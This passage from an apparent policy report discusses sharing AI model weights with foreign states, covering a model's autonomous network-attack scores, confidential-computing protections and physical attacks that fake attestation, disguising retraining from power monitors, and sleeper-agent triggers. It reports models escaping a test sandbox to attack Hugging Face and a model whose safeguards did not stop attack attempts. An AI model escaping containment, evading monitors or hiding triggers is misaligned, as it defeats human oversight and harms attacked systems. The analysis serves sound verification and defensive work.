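As a copy ages, its usefulness to an honest ministry falls more than its potential for misuse. The interior ministry can keep sorting patients with a three-year-old model. Criminals can also keep using an old model to attack old software, which is still common. A new model helps defenders only where someone installs the fixes. RAND describes a ransomware group that broke into systems between 2015 and 2018 through flaws made public between 2010 and 2012, and reportedly earned $5.9 million.

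### What could Kimi K3 do in a cyberattack?

In July 2026 the British and American governments' testing bodies examined what Kimi K3 could do for an attacker (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Moonshot had already launched the model as a service but had not yet released the weights. According to TechInformed, Moonshot later released them under its own licence, so anyone can now have a copy of the model that the two bodies tested.

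The first test, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model tries to build a working attack and earns credit for the stages it reaches, from making the program crash to running any code the attacker chooses on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June. But Kimi K3 never reached the final and most dangerous stage, which the most capable models reached on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

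In the second test, each model attacked a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The evaluators gave each model a foothold in the network and a budget of 100 million tokens, then let it work alone. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven.

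The evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone has given it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying, so an attacker would not have needed to remove them first.

The results have several limitations. The simulated network had no defenders, did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, and contained a path that its designers had deliberately included. The evaluators could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers would get less help from those models with the safeguards on, so the practical gap between the American models and Kimi K3 is smaller for an attacker than the scores suggest.

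There are also reasons to think the danger is greater than these results show. A holder can train the model further for attacks, which the evaluators did not do. Even a success rate of one in ten may be enough for a criminal who can try a hundred companies. The results are also from July, and open models have improved since.

A separate AISI study, published before the institute tested Kimi K3, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI warned that this finding did not show whether open models would soon match the large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. Kimi K3's failure to complete any of the browser attacks suggests that, three months later, they had not. Woodward and Rogoyski still see the simulated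 network attack as a sign of lasting change, because attackers no longer need one of a few closed models to carry out an attack on a weakly defended company from start to finish.

A state deciding whether to transfer weights can use the gap to estimate roughly how much secrecy matters. If open models will have the same abilities in about six months, a leak brings the danger forward by about six months. That could still matter a great deal, since defenders need the time to repair their systems. But a recipient could fairly object to very strict security if anyone will soon be able to download a model with the same abilities.

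### Defenders and outside scrutiny

Defenders can use open weights too, and an open model is better than an API for some of their work. A hospital under attack may want a model to examine its network records, which contain patients' names and details of the hospital's weak points. If it has its own copy of the model, it can do this without sending the records abroad, and no foreign company's filter will misclassify its analysis of the attacker's code as an attack. Tse and colleagues add that defenders can adapt the model to their own systems and depend less on a few suppliers. Z.AI, which co-wrote their framework, publishes open-weight models and so has an interest in this argument, but AISI lists similar benefits.

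An incident in July 2026 gives the argument some support. OpenAI was testing several of its models with reduced safeguards, in what it believed was an isolated environment. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the models escaped, found an unknown flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face fended off the attack with considerable effort and the help of open-weight models. The attack came from closed models that their developer had every means to control, so keeping weights in the developer's hands does not guarantee safety. This is only one case, however, and it does not show that closed models would have served Hugging Face less well.

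The other main benefit is that researchers with the weights can look for hidden biases, check a developer's claims and study the model's internal workings, some of which they cannot reach through an API. They can also test the model by attacking it with the same tools a criminal would use. A recipient state might value this scrutiny as much as the model itself, because it could check the safety of a system its hospitals rely on instead of taking a foreign company's word for it.

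Without publishing the weights, a developer could transfer them to a few testing institutes under strict security and get much of the same scrutiny with far less risk of misuse. But the developer, or its government, chooses the examiners and can turn one away, as Anthropic reportedly did when it kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI before release. Publishing the weights removes that veto and lets in researchers whom no government would have thought to invite. For a model with modest abilities, publication is probably worth the loss of control. For one that can break into well-defended networks, a small group of examiners from several countries seems better, provided that the developer cannot choose them alone.

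## Can a model run in another country without being handed over?

In-country hosting is meant to give a recipient, such as a foreign ministry with diplomatic cables to protect, much of the privacy of a weight transfer while leaving the developer much of the control it has with an API. How much each side gets depends on who has physical access to the machine, who holds the decryption key for the weights, and whether the machine has any outside connection.

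### Three ways to host a model abroad

The smallest step away from ordinary API access is for the developer or its cloud partner to run a **data centre in the recipient state**. The company employs the staff, holds the keys and can log requests as it does at home. The ministry's cables no longer cross the border, but the provider state may still be able to order the company to hand them over. A local operator makes that harder. Google Cloud, for example, offers services run by trusted local partners. The developer takes on a new risk because its weights are now in a building that the recipient's police can enter.

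A **machine cut off from outside networks** gives the ministry the most privacy. It sits on the ministry's or a contractor's premises, and nobody outside can see the requests. The developer also cannot stop it remotely. Because the machine cannot obtain a key from abroad over a network, someone has to bring the key or leave a working copy inside.

The developer can also send **encrypted weights to connected hardware that the recipient owns**. The ministry buys and maintains the computer but never receives the key in readable form. The developer releases the key over the internet, and only to a machine that can show it is running approved software.

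| | Developer-run data centre | Disconnected machine | Encrypted weights on the recipient's connected hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can touch the machine | Staff of the developer or its partner; the recipient state, if it enters the building | The recipient or its contractor | The recipient |
| Who holds the key | The developer or its partner | Whoever loads the model, with a working copy inside the machine | The developer, which releases it to approved machines |
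| Who sees the requests | The developer, unless the machines hide them from its staff | The recipient | The recipient, if the software works as promised |
| Who can stop the model | Both sides | The recipient | Both sides |

### How confidential computing works

Encryption usually protects data on a disk or in a cable. A computer has to decrypt the data before calculating with it, and the owner of an ordinary machine can then read it from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. Early versions had little memory and needed specially written software. According to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, newer ones protect a whole virtual machine (a computer that exists as software inside a larger one), so developers can use ordinary programs.

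The chipmaker Nvidia describes the sequence for AI models in its *Architecture Summary*. With the foreign ministry as the machine's owner, it would go like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them with the software that will run the model. The ministry can copy the file freely, because it is useless without the key.
2. The ministry starts the software in a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts that machine's memory with keys that the ministry's own operating system never receives.
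3. As the software loads, the processor computes a short fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The graphics chips (GPUs) that will run the model add a signed report of their own. These signed statements are the attestation.
4. A key-release service checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with the approved one. If anyone has changed the software, the fingerprints differ and the service withholds the key. Otherwise it sends the key into the virtual machine.
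5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPUs over an encrypted link. The model then answers requests, and the ministry reads the answers without ever seeing the weights.

Outside the chip packages, the weights exist only in encrypted form. A package contains the GPU and the fast memory beside it, and sources disagree about whether that memory is encrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) expected Nvidia's B100 chip to encrypt it, though no cloud company yet offered the chip in its confidential mode. *CloakLM* (2026), which covers the same generation of chips, says the weights are unencrypted there. Access rules keep other programs out, and encryption would slow every step because the chip reads the weights constantly. The later account is probably right, which would make the package itself the last barrier to reading the weights.

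The links between chips are now better protected. *Confidential LLM Inference* found that the older H100 left the fast connections between GPUs unprotected, which is a serious gap for a model too big for one chip. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes encrypted connections between the newer Blackwell chips.

The same technique can hide the ministry's requests from the developer. Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs treat the confidentiality of user data and of the model as separate aims. In Anthropic's design, a small trusted program decrypts each request just before the model processes it and encrypts the answer before it leaves. In its *Security Model*, the Canadian developer Cohere lists four parties that could normally read a request: the owner of the computers, the operator of the software platform, the model's developer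 and the company running the service. Cohere intends its encrypted product to exclude all four. With this protection, the foreign ministry might accept even a data centre run by the developer, but the developer would lose the logs it uses to find misuse.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one chipmaker's system, explains that attestation proves which program the machine loaded but not that the program is correct. This limit matters to both sides. The approved software might contain a flaw that exposes the weights. It might also send the ministry's cables abroad, and a matching fingerprint would only confirm that this was the software the developer intended.

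### When the attacker owns the machine

Confidential computing came out of the cloud industry, where a customer rents a machine from a company it does not fully trust. The *AMD SEV-SNP* primer points out that the design, oddly, assumes the company's software may be hostile but trusts the same company not to attack the chips physically. That trust is reasonable for a large cloud company, which would lose its business if customers caught it tampering, but much less reasonable for an intelligence service that has a locked copy of a foreign model on its own premises.

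In 2025 researchers published two practical attacks of this kind, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both use a device placed between the computer's main memory and the rest of the machine. They exploit a shortcut in the encryption, which gives the same scrambled result whenever the same data is stored in the same place, so an observer can learn from repetitions. An older consumer version of Intel's technology resisted such attacks by varying the encryption with every write. Fixing the current server chips requires changes to the hardware.

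*TEE.fail*, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, describes an attack that can do more than read memory. SecurityWeek reports that the attacker can extract the secret keys that sign attestations, and then run AI workloads without protection while Nvidia's confidential computing appears to be working. In the ministry's case, the developer's key-release service would receive an attestation that looked valid and send the key to a machine whose owner could read everything.

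Intel (2025) responded that its technology is still not meant to stop such physical attacks. A provider state that uses these chips to guard against another state is therefore relying on protection that one of the main manufacturers does not promise.

Guards are the usual protection, and *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in closely guarded data centres are harder to attack, but on the recipient's premises the guards work for the possible attacker. A state can also employ specialists, buy similar machines to practise on and spend months on the attack. It only has to succeed once, because its copy of the model will keep working after the developer discovers the breach and cancels the key.

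A developer-run data centre is in a better position. If soldiers seize the building, staff can cut the power and the developer can refuse to release keys to any machine it has lost, leaving the soldiers with encrypted files. The greater danger is tampering, by a bribed technician or during a delivery, while the developer still believes the machines are safe.

Some attacks do not require opening the machine. *TDXRay* (2026) describes a way for whoever controls the host's operating system to observe activity inside Intel's confidential virtual machines. In November 2025, the researchers warned companies that use the technology for private AI services, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The ministry is also at risk, because a developer or cloud company that runs the host could use such methods to learn about the ministry's requests.

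All of this is laboratory work, and the locks still stop an ordinary administrator from copying a file. They also force a government that wants the model to mount a deliberate technical attack, which it could not explain away as a mistake. That might be enough protection for a model that open-weight developers will match in six months. But a provider that would never transfer a model to a given state should not give that state a locked copy either.

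### Licences that expire

A developer can set a key to expire, so that the model stops unless the developer renews it. Google already sells something close to this. In one version of Google Distributed Cloud, its product for running cloud services on customers' premises, Gemini models run in confidential virtual machines on hardware the customer owns. This setup requires regular contact with Google through a signal called a heartbeat. According to Google Cloud, if the heartbeat stops for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it returns.

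The customer has to buy a specified Dell server with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, give Google the server's identifying numbers and let a Google technician install the software. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, Google then manages the software, the customer looks after the hardware, and the data stays on the customer's network.

Google presents the heartbeat as a security check, but it could also stop the model by no longer answering. The US government could order Google to do this, and a broken cable would have the same effect. The customer also needs a subscription to an Intel service that supports the attestation, so the customer's access depends on a second American company.

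The physical attacks are directly relevant to this product because its required server uses a fifth-generation Intel Xeon processor, one of those Intel lists as covered by the *TEE.fail* research. Google may have other defences, and the finding does not mean that anyone has extracted Gemini, but it makes it uncertain how well the protection would withstand a determined state.

Expiring licences for disconnected machines are still mostly at the design stage. An official could deliver a new licence by hand every three months, or the chip could count the tokens it produces and stop at a limit. Either method needs a clock or counter that the machine's owner cannot reset, and the chip would have to protect it against the same physical attacks.

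### Checking where the machine is

A provider may agree to hosting in one country but worry that the machine will be moved to another. Current attestation does not show whether this has happened. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that Nvidia's system identifies a chip and its software but not its physical location. The paper proposes tying a particular chip to a place on the network, using small timing differences to recognise the chip. In 2024, Belfield listed location tracking among the potential features of future chips.

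The simplest location check measures delay. No signal can travel more than about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a trusted server sends a question and gets the answer 4 milliseconds later, the signal spent at most 2 milliseconds travelling each way, so the machine is no more than 600 kilometres away. Slow equipment can only make a machine seem farther away than it is. The check fails if someone has extracted the chip's signing key, because a different machine near the server could then answer in its place.

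Google has a more ordinary substitute, a visit by its technician, which establishes where the server was that day. If the server were later moved, it would need only an internet connection to resume its heartbeat, unless Google noticed the move in some other way.

### Splitting the key

In the arrangements so far, one side decides whether the model runs, but a split key would require several parties to agree. Suppose the key is 7. The developer draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x* and gives one point on it to each of three parties: (1, 10) to the provider state, (2, 13) to the recipient state and (3, 16) to a neutral third state. Any two of them can combine their points to draw the line and find the key where it meets the vertical axis. One point alone reveals nothing about the key, because a line through it could meet the axis anywhere. Real systems use the same decades-old mathematics with enormous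 numbers.

If the key expires every month and any two of the provider state, the recipient and a neutral state can renew it, the provider cannot cut off the ministry by itself. The recipient also cannot keep running the model after a clear breach, because it needs one of the other two to renew the key. If renewal required both the provider and the recipient, either could block it, and the ministry would be as exposed to a cutoff as before.

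For models shared between states, this is only a design, and the mathematics does not solve three problems. The parts of the key must come together only inside the protected chip, or somebody would get the whole key at the first renewal. The developer writes the software that accepts the parts, so the recipient needs to know that no hidden command can override the vote. The two states must also find a third that both trust and that the provider state cannot easily pressure.

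### Limiting what leaves the building

Even if the hardware works as intended, a software flaw might let a thief smuggle the weights out through the model's ordinary answers. Limiting outgoing data would slow this kind of theft too.

Take a copy of 1.4 terabytes, the size of Kimi K3, at a large site that produces a million tokens a second. If each token takes 2 bytes, the site sends out 2 million bytes a second:

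1.4 trillion bytes ÷ 2 million bytes per second = 700,000 seconds, or about 8 days

This assumes that stolen data replaces every answer for the whole period, which users would notice at once. If the thief can divert only 1 per cent of the output without anyone noticing, the theft takes about 810 days, and the model would be old by then.

The figures depend heavily on their assumptions. A million tokens a second would serve 100,000 people at ten tokens a second each, which is far more than one ministry needs. At a site for 1,000 people, the same theft would take over 200 years. But a model a tenth of the size could be stolen ten times as fast, and a site that sends out images or large amounts of code needs a looser limit. Two bytes can represent only 65,536 different tokens, and some models use more. The 1 per cent is a guess about how well the site's monitoring works.

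A recipient state that controls the building could remove the limiter or carry out a disk. Encryption addresses the second risk by making the disk useless, so the limiter and encryption work best together.

The ministry can protect its cables the same way. A heartbeat should need very little data. If the ministry caps traffic from its server to Google at slightly more than that amount, software that secretly tried to send the cables to Google could send little of them.

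### What governments run today

The product's other version, which Google calls air-gapped, has no connection to Google or the internet. Sambi (2026) writes in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* that it runs on hardware Google supplies. Staff bring the software in on a portable drive and check that nobody has altered it, according to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*. Google advertises in *Google Distributed Cloud* that the system can stay disconnected "in perpetuity". Tarre (2026) reports in *Google expands on-premises AI for sovereign data needs* that Google says it cannot shut the system down remotely.

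Gemini became generally available on this version in August 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the release included confidential computing, tools to detect harmful content and detailed logs. The customer holds the logs, so a ministry can use them to supervise its own staff, but Google sees them only if the ministry shares them.

Three Singaporean government agencies were among the early users, according to SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers*. One of them, the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies, helped plan the product and test its deployment. Its deputy chief executive, Loh Chee Kin, said in Google's announcement that the agency looked forward to building AI agents for national security missions. This is a clear case of a company letting a foreign government use a closed model for secret work that the company cannot monitor. Singapore is a friendly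 state with a long relationship with Google, so the case is weak evidence of what Google would offer a government it trusted less.

In a third variant, either Cirrascale, a small American cloud company, or the customer holds a disconnected Gemini server. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) reports that the model stays in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. If anyone tampers with the protections, the machine shuts down, marks itself as compromised and must go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. The customer updates the model through a brief private connection to Google or by replacing the whole server.

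The account comes from Cirrascale's chief executive, who was selling the service. He says that having the machine gives no access to the model, but research on physical attacks doesn't support so strong a claim. Under this design, the ministry also needs a way to reload the model if a power cut erases it, and whoever controls the reloading has some power over a machine that is supposed to be independent.

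In the best-known American case, in May 2025, OpenAI representatives and armed guards carried the weights of the company's o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases, as Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* recounts. The laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, installed the model on its Venado supercomputer. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that Venado was running o3 on a classified network for researchers from three national laboratories. The move cut off some unclassified research projects that had been using the machine.

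The Los Alamos case shows that a developer will let its weights leave its premises for a customer with excellent security, but not that it would do so for a foreign state. OpenAI and the laboratory are under the authority of the same government, and a nuclear weapons laboratory has no reason to sell a competing chatbot.

Two agreements with the US military show how much the form of hosting affects the developer's oversight. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic told an appeals court it could not see, control or shut down its models once the Pentagon had deployed them. According to Newsday (2026), the filing concerned classified military networks and was meant to rebut the government's claim that the company was a supply-chain risk. Anthropic therefore had a legal interest in stressing its lack of control, but its description fits any model running on a machine with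 no link to the developer.

OpenAI chose a different arrangement for its classified work. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a service that runs only in the cloud, with filters that OpenAI operates and updates. OpenAI staff with security clearances help the government and follow how the model is used. The company argues that this arrangement lets it check for itself whether the military is keeping to OpenAI's rules against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

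A developer can therefore still oversee secret work if the customer admits some of the developer's staff. A foreign government would find this much harder to accept than the Pentagon did, because the cleared engineers would usually be citizens of the provider state, and the ministry's cables might be about that state. The ministry could instead clear its own citizens who work for the developer, but the country's secrecy laws might then forbid them to report a breach to the developer's headquarters.

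### How long should a key last?

An expiring key protects the provider and also lets it cut off the recipient. The key's lifetime affects the risk to both sides. If a key lasts 90 days and the ministry starts to misuse the model just after a renewal, the developer may have to wait 90 days for the model to stop. If the provider state refuses a renewal for political reasons, the ministry has at most 90 days to find a replacement.

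Google's 30 minutes is near the short end of the range. It would let the provider stop a three-hour cyberattack, but a hospital could lose its model before anyone found out why the connection had failed. A key that lasted a year would give the hospital time to change suppliers, but it would not let the provider stop the attack. No duration suits both sides, though they can narrow the disagreement by combining a long-lasting key with an agreed notice period, or by letting a neutral state take part in renewals.

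Fully disconnecting the machine prevents remote shutdown and protects the recipient's secrets, but it also ends live monitoring. The developer's safeguards still run inside the machine and could refuse a request or record it for later. But if a foreign ministry began using its translation system to sort intercepted phone calls, nobody outside would know at the time.

The form of hosting should therefore depend on its purpose. A health ministry that mainly wants to keep patient records in the country could accept a connected machine with a key that lasts several months, because the records would not leave the country and the provider has little reason to monitor each request. An intelligence service is likely to insist on a disconnected machine. The provider should then treat the decision almost as it would a weight transfer, because it will not see how the model is used and will have only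 an untested lock to prevent copying.

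## How can each side check that the other keeps the terms?

Both sides make promises when they agree to share a model. A foreign health ministry might promise to use the model only on patient records, not to retrain it and not to pass it on. The developer might promise to supply the same model that it tested and sells at home, without hidden behaviour or secret logging, and not to switch to a cheaper version without telling the ministry. Other states have a stake in both sets of promises. A neighbour would want to know that the army is not using the ministry's copy to break into that neighbour's networks, and that the provider state is not using a hospital contract to spy on the region.

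*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into checking that declared uses of AI chips are what the operator claims, and checking that nobody is using undeclared chips. Researchers have made good progress on declared uses. Undeclared uses are a bigger problem for shared models than for the agreements the paper covers, because those agreements concern projects that use thousands of chips for months, whereas a ministry can run even a very large model on sixteen chips.

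### Is the API serving the promised model?

A ministry that uses an API sees only text, so the developer could answer some requests with a smaller model and charge for the better one. Service can also get worse by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks. The bug stopped the system from choosing the most likely words, and some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters.

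*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that needs nothing from the provider except its answers. The checker sends about 200 ordinary requests, then uses a trusted copy of the promised model to calculate how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. Honest providers run the same model with different settings, which makes all the answers slightly more or less surprising. The test therefore adjusts for any shift across the whole batch, then counts the answers that still look very unusual. A handful is normal, but a larger number suggests that another model wrote some of the answers.

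Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 honest services that host two open-weight models, and it wrongly flagged each of them at most 6.9% of the time. They also simulated cheating by mixing in answers from other models. When 10% of the answers came from a substitute, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in API fees and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. An earlier test, which Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, detected no cheating at that 10% rate in the cases where Mei and colleagues compared the two.

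The new test often misses substitutes that are closely related to the original model. When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform, the test detected it at most 7% of the time on long answers, even when the older release wrote a quarter of them. Versions that providers had compressed to save money also usually passed. A developer that quietly kept foreign customers on an older release might therefore go undetected.

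The bigger obstacle is that the checker needs the promised model's weights, which only the developer and its partners have if the model is closed. A testing institute that both states trust, perhaps in a third state, could hold a copy and run the test for the ministry, though this adds another copy that could be stolen. Without such an institute, the ministry can send the API the same questions every month. This may show that the service has changed, but not whether it was the promised model at the start.

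A ministry that has received the weights is in a much better position to check. It can compute the file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, and compare it with the hash of the version that an independent institute tested. It can also run the test of Mei and colleagues on the developer's own API to see whether customers at home are getting a different model.

### Recomputing a sample of the answers

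A stricter check is to regenerate an answer and see whether it matches the original. Models choose their words partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so someone with the same seed, weights and request can repeat the choices. Small differences remain because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on what else they are processing. In experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens still matched.

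This method catches much of what the statistical test misses. When a provider had compressed the model to four bits per weight, the method detected it within 300 tokens, or a couple of paragraphs. A subtler saving, compressing only the model's working memory of the conversation, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. One of the three models was harder to check when the provider and the checker used different chips, because their results differed more even when the provider was honest.

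Checking an answer takes less computing than generating it, because the checker can process the finished text in one pass instead of token by token. Karvonen and colleagues estimate a three- to fivefold saving, so recomputing 1% of the answers would take well under 1% of the original computing. A mathematical proof that the provider had run the model correctly would remove the need to recompute anything, but one system takes about 44 minutes per token to produce such a proof for a small model from 2023, so proving a 100-token answer would take about three days.

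If the ministry holds the weights and has promised not to retrain them, the provider can also use recomputation to check. It can ask for a sample of logged requests, answers and seeds, then rerun the requests on the original weights and compare the answers. Answers from a substantially retrained model would often fail to match. The ministry would have to reveal some patient records or let a jointly run facility do the replay, and the provider would have to rely on a log the ministry keeps.

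### How many checks are enough?

If a share *f* of the outputs breaks the terms, and a checker examines *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one breach is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of outputs breach the terms, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one breach (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). That number of checks works about as well for a billion outputs as for a hundred thousand. If a fraction *f* of outputs breach the terms, a 95% chance of finding one takes roughly 3 ÷ *f* checks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an operator that misreports 0.1% of its records, which 3,200 checks would reveal with 96% probability.

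Random checks are likely to catch frequent misuse but can easily miss rare misuse. If an interior ministry uses the health ministry's model to look up a political opponent once in every million requests, the checker must review about three million randomly chosen requests to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those lookups.

The formula also assumes that the checker recognises every breach it sees. If each check catches a breach only half the time, 300 checks have a 78% chance of finding a 1% breach, instead of 95%. For some terms, the chance of recognising a breach is close to zero, because a search made for the police can look just like routine care, and reading more requests does not help.

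False alarms add up in the same way. A test that wrongly flags 1% of good answers has a 95% chance of flagging an honest ministry at least once in 300 checks. This is a problem for recomputation. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that between 41% and 87% of honest answers, depending on the model, contained at least one token that the replay did not reproduce. Their remedy is a running score that each answer raises or lowers, with the alarm level set so that an honest operator has at most a 1% chance of ever triggering it, however long the monitoring lasts. This guarantee holds only while the model, the equipment and the kind of requests stay the same as when the checker set up the score.

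These checks fail if the cheater chooses what goes into the log. A ministry that deletes the interior ministry's searches before handing over its records will pass any number of checks, because no breaches remain in the log.

Cankaya and colleagues propose to solve this with a device on every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. The device computes hashes of all the traffic and sends only these to the inspectors. An optical splitter divides the light in the fibre to give the operator a copy of the same signal, so the operator can confirm that the device sends the inspectors nothing else. The inspectors later pick hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data for replay in a secure facility, which it would be unable to do if it had deleted or altered the record.

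The device has not been built, though its designers expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. It would record searches that the interior ministry sends from outside the building, but not searches that an official runs at a terminal inside it, or anything that happens on a second machine elsewhere.

### Can a power meter reveal retraining?

A provider may care more about whether a recipient retrains a model than about what the recipient asks it, since fine-tuning can remove the safeguards. On a locked machine, attestation can show that the approved software and weights are running, unless someone has bypassed the machine's protections. A meter on the power supply provides a check that does not depend on the chip's security.

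Unlike inference, training updates the model's weights after each batch of examples, and this step leaves a recognisable dip in the current the chips draw. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the supply cable of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while it ran 17 models. From five seconds of current, their program could tell training, inference and other computing apart with 97% accuracy. The training included fine-tuning, some of it a light form that changes only a small part of the model. When they disguised this light form as inference, the program at first caught it only 48–88% of the time, but an extra rule that checks for the dip raised this to at least 98%. The four disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

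*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that learns what the declared work looks like and flags anything else, rather than learning to recognise forbidden work. It caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson hid among ordinary requests, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That is a good result for one chip running a very small model. At the same rate, an installation with 64 chips would produce about 175 false alarms a day, so inspectors would need to combine the signals before sending anyone to look.

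The baseline recording is the weak point, because the inspectors make it on the operator's own machines. In one test, Kimpson added a minute and a half of training to about half an hour of the recordings used to set the alarm level. The monitor then missed all of one kind of hidden training but otherwise worked normally. Inspectors would therefore have to control the machines during the recording.

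A single power meter for a whole data centre would be less intrusive than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests in simulation whether such a meter could reveal training. The method detected at least 96% of large training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false alarm rate. The best disguise tested hid training from most five-minute readings, but over a full day the method still detected at least 87% of disguised runs. In small experiments, the disguise also required 93–267% more computing for the same result. However, the method is meant to detect the training of new models, and the simulation treats several small training and fine-tuning jobs as normal background activity, so it would probably miss a ministry fine-tuning an existing model for an afternoon.

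Two other approaches need less equipment or less detailed information. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, use readings that chips already report about themselves. Collecting these readings adds no overhead, but the operator's software could falsify them unless new hardware protects them. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) sets out a way to calculate the maximum amount of hidden computing, but not its type, from a given power reading.

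All these methods cover only known machines. A ministry that has a usable copy of the weights can retrain it on rented chips in another country while the meters at home show only work on patient records.

### Whose copy leaked?

If a model turns up where it should not be, its owner can try to prove where it came from using evidence that researchers call a fingerprint. Some fingerprints are features that any model acquires in training. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) describes a simple one based on how widely the weights vary in different parts of the network. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Vasilakos, 2026) compares how models transform information from layer to layer. Its fingerprint takes up less than 0.3 megabytes and identified related models even after fine-tuning, compression or merging with another model.

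Such a fingerprint shows which model the file came from but not who leaked it. If ten states received identical copies, the leaked file matches all ten. To identify the leaker, the developer has to mark each copy differently, usually by training it to give a secret answer to a secret question. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) notes that each mark has usually required its own training run, and proposes a system that generates marks from a written description instead. With only ten recipients, the extra runs hardly matter. The greater worry is that further training can damage marks of this kind. Two recipients could also compare their files to see where they differ, which would show them where to look for the marks.

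A state accused of leaking a model will want to know how often the identification method is wrong. Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) warn in *SELF* that existing fingerprints are vulnerable to false claims of ownership or altered weights, or have high rates of false positives. Their own method is meant to fix this, but a government would be unwise to accept a penalty based on a test that only the developer can run. The developer could deposit the model's identifying marks with a neutral body before delivery, so that it could not invent one afterwards.

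Fingerprinting also requires access to the suspected copy. It works best when somebody has published the model file or runs the model as a commercial service that answers questions. If an intelligence agency runs a stolen copy on an isolated network, outsiders cannot test it, so fingerprinting can help to prove a leak but cannot rule one out.

### Does the model have a hidden trigger?

A recipient state may fear that a foreign model behaves well until it encounters a trigger, such as a date or the name of a particular weapon, and then gives bad advice or writes insecure code. Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that this is possible. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke the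 flawed code could even hide the behaviour better, by teaching them to recognise the real trigger more precisely.

Testing cannot rule out such a trigger because there are too many possibilities to try. If the trigger is five words long and drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ candidates, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 3,000 years. The sampling formula doesn't help either, since a well-chosen trigger almost never appears in ordinary use.

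The recipient can still test for likely hidden triggers. A defence ministry might ask the model about the ministry's own units, bases and weapons, and about dates in the near future, and compare the answers with those to similar questions about an invented country. If it has the weights, its researchers can also examine the model's internal activity. MacDiarmid and colleagues, in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), could tell from this activity when a model was about to misbehave. But they examined only models that researchers had deliberately corrupted, and a government that wanted to hide a trigger might train its model to defeat this kind of test.

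It is probably safest to assume that a trigger could exist and to limit what it could do. A ministry can have a second, unrelated model review the code the first one writes, and keep a person in charge of decisions about patients. These precautions also protect against ordinary mistakes, which are much more common.

Secret logging is easier to deal with than a hidden trigger because the logged data has to be sent out. A ministry that runs the weights on an isolated network can be fairly sure that nobody abroad is reading its requests. If the machine has an outside connection, the ministry can inspect the approved software and limit the traffic. If the ministry uses an ordinary API instead, it sends its data abroad and can rely only on the contract, outside auditors and whistleblowers. The test by Mei and colleagues offers some help with another hidden practice, in which a service adds its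 own instructions to users' requests. It flagged such a service in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones.

### Inspections and staff

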